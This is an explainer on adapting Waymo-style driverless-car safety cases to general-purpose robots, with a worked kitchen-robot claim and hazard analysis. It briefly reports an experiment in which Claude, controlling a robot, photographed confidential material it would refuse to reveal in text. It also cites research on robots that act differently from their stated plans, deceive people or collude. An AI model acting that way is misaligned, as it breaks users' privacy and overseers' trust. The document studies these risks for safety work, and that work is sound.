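# Driverless-car safety cases as a model for developers of general-purpose robots

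## Safety cases, driverless cars and general-purpose robots

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear and oil companies wrote safety cases long before driverless-car companies adapted the practice to AI systems that move among the public. Waymo, the Alphabet company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has published its approach at length. Developers of general-purpose robots, which are meant to do many different physical tasks on request, now also need to show that a machine that learned its behaviour from data can work next to people without hurting them. Several engineering firms and researchers think these developers should borrow from driverless-car safety cases. How well that would work depends on how much of the driverless-car companies' method relies on facts about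 driving.

### What a safety case contains

The usual definition of a safety case for autonomous products comes from UL 4600, a standard that the American testing and certification company UL first published in 2020. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition for Waymo. Under it, a safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that must provide a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for one specified use in one specified environment. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, taken from a British defence standard, differs by a single word.

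The end of that definition matters for robots because a safety case covers a machine only for one use in one kind of place. A new use needs a new argument, or at least an extension of the old one.

Every safety case has a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what the developer asserts. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's driverless-car unit, gave a real example in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*: "our vehicles are sufficiently safe to be on public roads". The evidence is the test results, analyses and records behind the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. People most easily leave out the argument, because a large number of test results can look like one.

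In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins first defines the terms in this claim. "The pump" means the device described in a particular design document, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced the risk of every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. The developer then splits the top claim by hazard. If the log of credible hazards lists dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection, there are three smaller claims, one for each hazard. The developer keeps splitting claims until evidence can support each one directly.

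The reasoning in a safety case is inductive, so the evidence makes the claim more or less probable but does not prove it. A good case also records the circumstances in which the claim would fail. Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers what could cause harm and what prevents it. The confidence argument covers why anyone should trust the evidence. The operational argument covers what the people running the system have to do. If the three are mixed together, the result is a long document in which readers struggle to find the risks.

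Hawkins traces safety cases to three industrial disasters, the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, after which the practice spread to rail, aviation, medicine and defence. A British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, objects that the people who write them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then collect whatever supports it. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this worry and give it as one reason for publishing Waymo's approach. They describe the paper as an account of Waymo's methods and not the safety case itself, so outsiders can study how Waymo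 argues but cannot see the finished argument.

UL 4600 requires a safety case and supplies long lists of prompts, which are reminders of what the case ought to address. Beuse remarked that nobody can pick up the standard and design a vehicle to it. UL wrote the prompts in the 2020 edition for light road vehicles. According to its introduction, many of them will apply to other autonomous systems, but UL made no specific attempt to cover those systems. A robot developer who adopts the standard therefore gets the form of the argument but has to identify many of the hazards independently.

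### The Level 4 robotaxi

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 a human is responsible for the driving, and at Level 3 a human must step in when the system can't manage the conditions. A Waymo taxi is a Level 4 system, so nobody in the car has to be ready to drive. It performs the entire "dynamic driving task" and handles the fallback when something goes wrong, within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for. Waymo's remote staff can send the car information and direction, but Favarò and colleagues stress that the car keeps doing the driving.

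The domain can shrink as well as grow. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after some of them drove into an active construction zone. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in every market where it had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The restriction did not affect its business on city streets.

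SAE's definition of the driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. A robotaxi therefore does the same task wherever in its domain a passenger asks it to go.

### The general-purpose robot

A general-purpose robot has no fixed task. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalist robot as an AI system with a body that acts on the world in response to an instruction and sensor readings. It may be human-shaped or a pair of arms on wheels. Current generalist robots usually run on a robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can control robots across many tasks and sometimes many bodies.

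The kind that matters most here is the vision-language-action model, which takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) describes one popular way to build it. Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from large amounts of text and pictures how words relate to images. Such a model reads and writes in tokens, small units that mostly stand for pieces of words. The engineers reassign the tokens the model uses least to movements, so that one might stand for a small shift of the gripper to the left. People then operate a robot remotely through many tasks while its cameras record, and the engineers train the model on those recordings until it responds to an image and an instruction with the tokens for the movement the operator made. When the robot is in use, the model receives the current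 image and the words "clear the table" and outputs a movement, the arm moves, the camera supplies the next image, and the cycle repeats. Some newer models generate movements differently. In π0.5, as Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson explain in an essay on the safety of physical AI, a separate network called an action expert generates a short stretch of motion at once, using flow matching, a technique that turns random numbers step by step into a usable movement.

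That training method includes no rules about knives or children. The model imitates what people did in the demonstrations, drawing on whatever it retains from earlier training on text and pictures, and the institute concedes that researchers poorly understand how the two combine. Developers also cannot assume that a language model that behaves safely in chat will do so when it controls a robot. In one experiment the institute cites, Anthropic's language model Claude photographed confidential material at a user's request while steering a robot, though the same model refuses to give out a user's secrets in text.

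Suppose the owner of a home robot asks it to clear the kitchen table and load the dishwasher. The table has plates, glasses, leftovers and a sharp knife on it. The owner and a small child stay in the room.

A robotaxi should avoid touching anything around it, but a kitchen robot has to touch things to do its job, and it must press harder on a wet plate than on a wine glass. Some dangers also depend on what an object is and who is nearby. For example, a robot can endanger a child by gently handing over a knife, even though it hasn't collided with anyone. Alt and colleagues call specifying safe behaviour for a robot in a kitchen with a child an open problem, because there are too many possible scenarios to list.

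The developer could still write a safety case in Hawkins's manner. The top claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe when it clears a table and loads a dishwasher in a home with an adult and a small child present. The developer would have to specify the robot, including the version of its model, and the objects and people involved. Measurements of grip force could then support a claim about crushed fingers, and trials with a child-sized dummy could support a claim about the robot detecting who is beside the open dishwasher door. Up to this point, the case is much like the pump's. But if the owner then asks the robot to fry some eggs, the case contains nothing about hot oil, whereas a robotaxi's safety case still holds when a passenger chooses a new destination inside its domain.

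### How far each has come

Robotaxis are an ordinary public service in parts of the United States. Earlier in 2026, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, and it now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses figures from California's utilities regulator to count 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

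The available robot counts cover humanoids, an imperfect proxy because a general-purpose robot need not look like a person and a humanoid need not be general-purpose. China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and is expected to pass 100,000 for the year, according to an industry ministry official cited by Global Times (2026). Shipment counts are lower. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC puts worldwide shipments for the same six months at nearly 25,000, while the counts in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. Unsold stock and disagreement about what qualifies as a humanoid might each explain part of the gap.

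Few of these machines seem to be doing housework. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) says Counterpoint, another research firm, attributes most of the third-quarter growth to robots that serve or guide visitors in parks, shops and other public places. Factory and warehouse work remained at the proof-of-concept stage. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, at least two companies have promised to ship robots to homes in 2026.

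The institute also reports that current robot foundation models typically succeed at 80 to 90 per cent of attempts in controlled benchmarks, and expects them to do worse elsewhere. Even at 90 per cent per dish, a robot clearing a small meal would get all ten dishes to the rack only about 35 per cent of the time, assuming failures were independent. Most failures would be harmless, such as freezing with a plate in hand. The comparison with cars is still uneven, because Waymo's figures cover driving among the public, while a count of humanoids built or shipped does not measure hours worked near people.

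### Who wants to carry the method over

Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, makes the most explicit proposal. It argues that driverless cars have already forced engineers to deal with machines that work exactly as intended and still do the wrong thing in an unfamiliar situation. It recommends that developers of other physical AI first state how much of the task the machine performs without a human, and in what conditions. They should then look for limits on performance as well as faults, because older safety methods can miss problems such as a working camera that cannot make out a clean glass against a white table. Finally, they should build in physical limits, such as caps on speed and force, that hold whatever the AI model outputs. Exponent adds that a less automated machine with a narrower role may sometimes be the more practical product.

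UL's *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* presents car developers' methods of hazard analysis, safety cases and scenario-based testing as a "proven way" to assess AI systems before they are deployed in a warehouse or factory. Its evidence comes from cars, and it does not cover robots in the home. It also promotes Halos, a safety programme that the chip company NVIDIA built for autonomous vehicles and now extends to robots. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, NVIDIA vice president Rev Lebaredian justified the extension by citing the large overlap in hardware and software between cars and robots, and he emphasised testing in simulation. Rajesh Velegalati of Keysight, which makes design and test tools, warned in the same article that robots differ from cars in their degrees of freedom and failure modes, and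 that the rules for robots are less mature.

Exponent sells consulting on these questions, UL's commercial arm sells assessment and certification, and NVIDIA sells the chips and simulation software. Their advice may well be sound, but neither Exponent nor UL works through a safety case for an actual robot or offers evidence that a robot became safer because its developer followed the driverless-car model.

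Academic researchers, who have less commercial interest in the matter, reach part of the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, assume that a generalist robot will need a safety case. They argue that the case must rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests, because testing dangerous situations on real people would endanger them. They want evaluation to continue after release, as it does in autonomous driving. A survey of the field, *From bits to atoms* (2026), lists UL 4600 among the representative standards for AI systems with bodies, and safety cases among the core methods. Another, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), finds few comprehensive safety frameworks for humanoids and service robots and calls for standardized incident reporting, which driverless-car companies are already subject to.

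The doubts come mainly from writers in AI safety. Alt and colleagues agree that autonomous vehicles have the best-established safety practice of any physical AI, but say that this practice centres on avoiding collisions, while most physical work requires contact. They add that a multipurpose robot can do far more things than a car can. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that driverless cars have had notable accidents even though their safety goals, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules, are much better defined than a home robot's will be. Both groups have an interest in the matter because they are launching organisations to work on the problem, but their objection is more specific than any argument the vendors give for applying the driverless-car model to robots.

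The form of argument used in driverless-car safety cases should carry over to general-purpose robots, since it was first developed for nuclear reactors and oil platforms. The parts that depend on features of driving may not carry over. These features include a task that stays the same from one trip to the next, a roadside where a car in trouble can stop, and a long public record of how often human drivers crash.

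## How Waymo argues that its service is safe enough

Waymo's top-level goal is absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the risk left after all safety measures is low enough for society to accept. Favarò and colleagues argue that every activity carries some risk, so a developer cannot show that the risk is zero and has to show that it is acceptable. They add that American regulation already requires this of any vehicle on public roads.

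Nobody can measure "unreasonable" risk directly, so Waymo breaks the idea down using terms from the international car-safety standards. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It is unreasonable when people would find it unacceptable in the circumstances, according to what the standard ISO 26262 calls "valid societal moral concepts". An acceptance criterion is a stated condition that the developer must meet before judging the remaining risk, or residual risk, acceptable. A validation target is the value the developer uses to argue that it has met the criterion. For example, the criterion might be that driverless cars crash no more often than people driving on the same roads, and the target might be a number of crashes per million miles. Someone still has to decide which number society would accept, because the standards only define the terms.

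Waymo's safety claim covers the whole ride-hailing service, including dispatch, rider support, roadside assistance and remote assistance as well as the car. Likewise, if a kitchen robot got help from remote staff when it was stuck, the company's safety case would have to cover those staff.

### Three classes of hazard

Waymo sorts hazards, or potential sources of harm, into three classes. Architectural hazards come from how engineers built the platform, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors sit. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as getting too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from running the service in a complicated world. Favarò and colleagues give the examples of badly secured cargo and a malicious person getting into the vehicle. The classes overlap, and Waymo uses them partly to divide work among its teams.

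The table-clearing robot has hazards in each class. A plate in its gripper might block its wrist camera, which would be an architectural hazard. Swinging a knife past the child would be a behavioural hazard, and a stranger taking over the robot's remote connection would be an in-service operational hazard.

For each known hazard, Waymo traces a chain of events that could end in an injury. Something in the scene triggers hazardous behaviour, which causes harm only if someone is exposed to it and nobody brings it under control in time. A developer can take measurements at any point in this chain. Crash counts are lagging indicators because they record harm that has already happened, while signs of hazardous driving are leading indicators. For the robot, a cut finger would be a lagging indicator and a blade passing close to the child would be a leading one.

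The method assumes that the developer can list nearly all the hazards, find something to measure for each, and tell when its set of criteria is complete. For behavioural hazards, Waymo uses a framework with five dimensions to judge whether the set is complete.

### Five dimensions of behaviour

Severity potential is how bad the outcome could be. Waymo assesses it using the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), and research that estimates injuries from features of a crash such as the change in speed. A robot developer would need similar estimates for injuries from blades, broken glass and hot liquids.

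A road user's conflict role is either initiator, the one who first does something surprising, or responder, the one who has to react. The robot is the responder if the child runs under its arm, and the initiator if it turns towards the child while holding a knife. Including both roles helps a developer account for new risks that the machine introduces, as well as those familiar from human drivers.

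Behavioural capability covers obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts, and avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun. This dimension applies least well to a kitchen robot, because kitchens have no traffic code and the robot has to touch things to do its job. The developer would have to replace "collision" with something like "harmful contact" and then define which contacts are harmful.

Functionality status distinguishes a system in normal working order from a degraded one. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with human drivers are hard to find for degraded systems. A human driver can also have a burst tyre, but a failure in the automated driving system may have no human equivalent.

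Waymo wants to judge safety at two levels of aggregation, single events and overall rates, because a good overall rate can hide poor performance in a particular situation. For example, a robot that rarely drops things overall might still often drop wine glasses.

Each test method covers only some combinations of the five dimensions. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, for example, cover only the responder role with the car in normal working order, and they give weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Other methods have to cover the rest. A robot developer whose only evidence was the share of dishes successfully loaded would have no evidence about most of the combinations.

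### From development to release

Waymo divides its work on safety into three stages. In the first, which it calls "safety as an emergent development property", engineers design for a specified vehicle, service, operational design domain and scale of deployment, and the safety case includes their design practices. In the second, "safety as an acceptable prediction and/or observation", Waymo holds a readiness review, where it uses tests, simulations and data from earlier releases to predict how a new release will perform.

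The third stage, "safety as continuous confidence growth", begins once the release is on the road and staff can compare its performance with the prediction. Strong statistical confidence about actual harm takes years to build, so Waymo describes its crash data, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, as retrospective validation. It says it judges readiness by the methods in its safety case. When Favarò and colleagues published their paper in 2023, the company already had more than ten years of road data to inform its predictions. A company launching its first home robot would have no data from earlier releases.

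Waymo also has a procedure for checking whether its own safety case is believable, called the case credibility assessment. Reviewers work down from the top goal, asking whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together support the goal. They also work up from the data, asking whether each method is rigorous and covers enough situations. For a general-purpose robot, a thousand careful dish-loading trials in one laboratory kitchen could be rigorous but cover few situations. Finally, Waymo uses internal audits and feedback from operations to check that it does what its case describes.

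Waymo bases its claims on this assessment. For each method, it claims to have an explicit criterion that covers a stated part of the map. Two smaller claims support this one: the criterion is reasonable, and credible evidence shows that the system meets it. Staff write the supporting arguments in ordinary language in a table with columns for the context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments.

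### The twelve readiness criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo uses in a readiness review. Each criterion heads a branch of the safety case.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | Hazard class |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have found the causes of hazards and engineers have added and verified the necessary safeguards | All three |
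| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is, how much harm it could do, and whether staff are dealing with serious weaknesses | Architectural |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a measurable test for each requirement, and how much risk any unmet requirement leaves | All three |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car avoids crashes that others initiate, compared with a reference model of driving behaviour | Behavioural |
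| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers | Behavioural |
| Impeded progress | How often and how long the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly | Behavioural |
| Rules of the road compliance | Whether the car obeys traffic rules that staff have turned into testable requirements | Behavioural |
| Vulnerable road user interactions | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioural |
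| High severity assessment | How the car performs in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often staff still discover new ones | Behavioural |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug, judging each by its worst plausible outcome | Architectural and behavioural |
| Risk management | Whether staff review, approve and resolve on time the risks that remain above "very low" | All three |
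| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks in service and staff act on them, if necessary by suspending the service | All three |

Six of Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria concern only driving behaviour, and a robot developer would have to rewrite them. The other six could apply to almost any complex machine with little change. Several of these check whether people have completed a process properly, so a developer could start using them before it had much performance data.

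Waymo weighs the twelve results qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different sources of risk into a single number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. New criteria usually start as background information for reviewers, and some later become part of the formal review.

Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders from different parts of the company reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approves the targets before the evaluation begins, makes the final decision. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this kind of analysis before it releases safety-relevant software updates, enters entirely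 new areas or introduces new vehicle platforms.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude difficult conditions such as denser fog, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and limit each city's share of it. These limits reduce the number of people exposed if the prediction is wrong. A robot company could similarly release a new model to a few homes first and leave knives off the list of permitted objects.

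### What outsiders can and cannot check

Waymo compares its predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, but the 2025 paper does not give the numerical targets that the service must meet. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks.

Waymo does not appear to have published the full safety case either. When the 2023 paper came out, Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina said in *Waymo safety case autonomous vehicles av robotaxi* that developers typically share actual cases with regulators, because the cases often contain sensitive business information. In October 2025, someone on a mailing list for system-safety specialists asked whether a public, externally verified case existed. In *Waymo cars coming to London*, Ladkin (2025) replied that he didn't know and that he expected London to have a separate case. In late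 September, Waymo (2026) still directed readers to the paper on the twelve criteria.

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case programme, the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. By Waymo's account, they found that the programme followed an industry best-practice guide and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases.

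The audit covered how Waymo writes and manages its safety case. It is useful evidence that the company follows its own procedures, but it is not an independent finding that the cars are safe enough. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) gives regulators a more demanding question to ask an operator, which is whether its service has passed a safety case audit by qualified independent auditors.

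Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, promoted safety cases publicly before Waymo did. Its public Safety Case Framework shows the structure and topics of its case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format in which each goal branches into smaller goals and eventually into evidence. Waymo keeps its arguments in tables and has published its method and criteria instead of a full tree of claims. Aurora's outline is probably easier for a robot developer to copy, because it shows which claims the company thinks it has to support. Waymo's papers have more detail on how to judge whether the support is good enough.

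Complete public safety cases exist for smaller systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites one by Socha and colleagues for SMIRK, a machine-learning system that brakes automatically for pedestrians.

### Can a company judge its own case?

In 2021, Waymo proposed that US regulation of driverless cars begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. Leveson objects that people who write safety cases by starting from the conclusion will collect whatever supports it, and this objection matters more under such a system. In a 2013 message preserved in *Measurement + Control*, she complained that too many people see safety engineering as a way to prove a design safe. An engineer with that goal has less reason to look for ways the design could fail. Leveson has also argued that tree diagrams can encourage this bias because they present claims as if they were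 independent.

Even people who work on safety cases take confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the charge that developers always write the case at the end, but they accept that such bias is a credible concern. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce an unbiased case.

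Waymo added the columns for limitations and counter-arguments to combat the bias, and authors must say why they rejected each alternative. Certified safety experts who did not develop Waymo's methods lead the team that writes the case. The owners of those methods check the descriptions for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo also builds its arguments from methods its staff already use, which makes it harder to write an attractive argument that has little to do with the company's daily work.

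These are sensible precautions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) likewise recommend that developers search vigorously for "defeaters" (doubts that could undermine a claim) and record how they resolved them. But all the reviewers whom Favarò and colleagues describe work for Waymo, and the company has not published its completed tables of counter-arguments. Outsiders can therefore see that Waymo has a procedure for finding objections, but they can't judge how good those objections are. A small robot company would probably struggle to find as many independent reviewers on its own staff, so it would need outside reviewers more.

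### When AI developers borrow the format

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York criticise how AI alignment researchers, who try to make such models behave as intended, have borrowed the method (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). They write from the standpoint of safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases.

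Feakins and colleagues mainly object that alignment researchers concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds nothing dangerous and argues that it is therefore safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that in aerospace, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing tests without a crash is only part of the argument. They also found a published template that puts evidence directly under a claim about cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two. They warn that such cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what the developer had already decided.

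Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has similar worries but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. This seems right in principle, but their own example uses "X%" wherever a measured result should go, so it shows how a safety case would be organised but not that anyone can yet complete one.

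The criticism applies directly to robots that run on foundation models. Their developers may have started from a vision-language model trained by another company. They could not learn from testing the finished robot what the original training data contained or what the other company did to make the model safer. If they can't find out some other way, they should record the gap as a limitation.

### A worked claim for the kitchen robot

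Suppose the developer wants to show that the robot can safely carry the sharp knife from the table to the dishwasher while the child is in the room. The table below adapts Waymo's format to the claim that the developer has an explicit criterion for this hazard, that the criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the robot meets it. The distance and rate in the table are illustrative.

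| Part of the claim | Draft entry | Can the developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A specified robot and model version clears a table and loads a dishwasher in a home with one adult and one small child | Yes |
| Acceptance criterion | The robot never moves a knife blade while any part of the child is within 50 centimetres of it | Yes |
| Place on the map | Potentially severe cuts; robot as initiator or responder; avoidance of conflict and harmful contact; normal working order; overall rate | Partly, because the categories for cars need adapting |
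| Validation target | At most one breach in 1,000 knife transfers, with 95 per cent confidence | The number, yes; a justification for it, no |
| Argument that the criterion is reasonable | Data linking distance and breaches to injuries, and a comparison with adults doing the same chore | No |
| Evidence: detection | Tests of how reliably the robot recognises blades and children in varied kitchens | Yes |
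| Evidence: stopping | Measurements of how quickly the arm stops and how far it travels first | Yes |
| Evidence: whole task | About 3,000 knife transfers near a moving, child-sized dummy | Yes, in a laboratory |
| Evidence: coverage | Proof that the dummy and test kitchens adequately represent real children and homes | No |
| Evidence: field data | Records of breaches and injuries after release | No |
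| Limitations | Excludes a child grabbing a stationary knife, other sharp objects and faulty cameras | Yes |
| Counter-argument | The robot could leave the knife for the adult | Yes, but the developer must explain why it rejected this option |

The figure of 3,000 transfers comes from a simple calculation. If the robot breached the criterion once in every 1,000 transfers on average, and each transfer were independent, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* transfers would be 0.999 to the power of *n*. That chance falls below 5 per cent at about 3,000 transfers, so a run of that length without a breach would meet the target under the test conditions. At two minutes per transfer, the run would take about 100 hours of robot time, which would be feasible for a company. A single breach would mean a longer test, and a new model version would require either another test or an argument that the old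 results still apply.

Justifying the target is much harder. At the target rate, a robot that moved one knife a day would breach the criterion about once every three years. With 10,000 such robots in homes, there would be about ten breaches a day. Most would probably injure nobody, but the developer has no data on what proportion would injure someone. Waymo can compare its predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, but the robot's developer would first have to find out how often adults cut children while clearing a table.

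A partly completed case can still support a more limited decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case for an AI coding agent in a scenario about a company called RobotCorp. The paper does not claim that the agent is safe to deploy. It argues that RobotCorp could make that case later, once the company has put the specified controls in place and the evidence has met its objectives. The decision for now is whether to fund more work. The draft for the kitchen robot could likewise justify paying for the trials with the dummy, but not letting the robot carry knives in a family home. The counter-argument in the last row includes a simpler first product, a robot that clears everything else and leaves the knife for the adult.

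## Defining what a robot is cleared to do and listing its hazards

If a robot clears everything except the knife, its developer still has to define "everything" by stating which objects, places and people the clearance covers. The robot also has to detect when it meets something else. Driverless-car companies handle the equivalent problem by specifying an operational design domain.

### How a robotaxi's domain works

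Engineers have to be able to check every condition in an operational design domain. Besides roads, speeds and weather, the domain usually includes an area on a map and the times of day. Conditions such as weather need a threshold. To rule out heavy fog, for example, engineers have to decide how far ahead the sensors must still be able to see.

Location is the easiest condition to monitor. The car tracks its position on a detailed map, and its route planner can leave out every road beyond the boundary. Weather is harder, because the car has to estimate visibility from its own sensor readings. Staff who watch the forecast can help by not sending out cars when a storm is coming. Temporary changes are harder still. If a construction crew closes a lane overnight, the car has to recognise the cones and signs. Waymo's cars mishandled such a change before California barred them from freeways. When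 a Level 4 car can't continue within its domain, it has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

Companies widen a domain in stages. In a new city, a company typically starts with a trained person behind the wheel, then carries employees with nobody in the driver's seat, and later carries the public. It may add freeways or snow after that, following a separate review. Much of the earlier evidence still applies at each stage, because a car that yields to pedestrians in one city will probably yield to them in the next.

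A driverless car's safety case is manageable because the driving conditions vary but the task stays the same. Most of the serious harm a car could do involves a collision, so a company can concentrate on collisions and count them per million miles. The car can also usually avoid an unfamiliar object in the road, whether it is a mattress or a fallen branch. A table-clearing robot can't use the same default, because it has to pick up dishes it doesn't recognise.

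### When the user chooses the task

The number of combinations grows quickly when the owner chooses both the task and the objects. Suppose a household contains 200 types of object, the robot can perform 15 actions, such as lifting, pouring and wiping, and the developer distinguishes 10 household situations, such as a small child in the room or a lit stove. There are then up to 30,000 combinations of object, action and situation.

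- Cases with one object: 200 × 15 × 10 = 30,000
- Cases with a pair of objects: (200 × 199 ÷ 2) × 15 × 10 = 2,985,000

At two minutes per trial, one robot could test each single-object case once in 1,000 hours, but testing each pair once would take more than 11 years of continuous running. One trial per pair would also prove very little. The knife target in the previous section required about 3,000 transfers without a breach, and testing every pair to that standard would take about 34,000 years of robot time.

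The developer can't ignore the pairs, because some of the worst household dangers arise only when two ordinary things come together. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to clean the kitchen and mixes bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. People keep both products at home and use each safely. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a real robot with two more pairs: a lithium power bank with a pot of water, and a can of compressed air with a burner.

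Still, the raw count greatly overstates the work. Most pairs of objects, such as a spoon and a napkin, pose little danger, and some combinations are impossible, such as pouring a plate. The developer can also group objects that are dangerous in the same way. If the 200 types of object fall into 12 hazard classes, the 15 actions into 5 kinds and the 10 situations into 4, there are 78 pairs of classes (including pairs within a class) and 1,560 cases in all, which a small team could review by hand.

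However, the developer has to group items by the hazard they pose. A class called "cleaning products" would contain both bleach and ammonia, and a developer who tested a harmless pair of products from it might also clear the robot to use those two together, which can be deadly. Grouping also assumes that the robot behaves similarly across a class. This is risky with a learned model, which may recognise one brand of bottle and miss another. The developer would have to test several members of each class and record the assumption in the safety case.

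In other ways, the count is too low, because it leaves out quantity, order and history. Sinha and colleagues mention a container whose lid someone loosens partway through a task, which makes a previously safe grip unsafe.

### Contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors

A developer can learn from a list of combinations where to look for danger, but not what makes a case dangerous. In September 2026, Sinha and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that sorts the risks of generalist robots into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

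Contextual hazards depend on the wider situation as well as the robot's physical state. They include traditional robotics concerns, such as collisions, falls and excessive force, which Sinha and colleagues group under physical safety. They also include semantic hazards, such as giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old or leaving a blanket on a space heater.

Misalignment means that the robot acts against the values of the people affected, even though the user meant no harm. The robot may choose the wrong plan, as when the kitchen robot throws away leftovers that the owner wanted to keep, or carry out a good plan badly, as when it crushes a wine glass on the way to the dishwasher. Sinha and colleagues also worry about robots whose movements don't match their stated plans, such as one that says it will leave the knife alone and then picks it up. They count rude gestures and frightening movements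 as misalignment too, along with much more speculative dangers, such as robots that acquire resources, deceive people or collude with one another.

Adversarial actors either misuse what the robot can do or attack its software, sensors and network connection. Misuse ranges from an owner curious whether the robot will obey a mildly unsafe request to someone planning to injure a person. A robotaxi passenger has little opportunity for misuse because they can't tell the car how to drive. A general-purpose robot accepts instructions in ordinary language, and every new skill gives a malicious user something else to ask for.

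Waymo's three classes sort hazards by where they arise, while the taxonomy from Sinha and colleagues deals more with why an action is wrong, so a robot developer could use both. For example, swinging a knife past the child is a behavioural hazard in Waymo's scheme and a contextual hazard in the taxonomy from Sinha and colleagues.

Their categories overlap. For instance, they use switching off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance as an example of both unsafe context and misalignment. They also don't estimate how common or severe each kind of harm would be, though the developer of a table-clearing robot would have good reason to spend more time on broken glass than on collusion between robots.

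### Why a set of forbidden states is not enough

Robotics engineers usually define physical safety in terms of states. A state, *x*, records physical facts such as the robot's joint angles, its speed and the positions of nearby objects. Engineers mark a set of these states, *F*, as unsafe, and the robot is safe as long as *x* never enters *F*. The knife rule fits this definition, because *F* would contain every state in which the blade is moving and the child is within 50 centimetres of it. Once engineers have specified *F*, they can use decades of work in control theory and motion planning to keep the robot out of those states.

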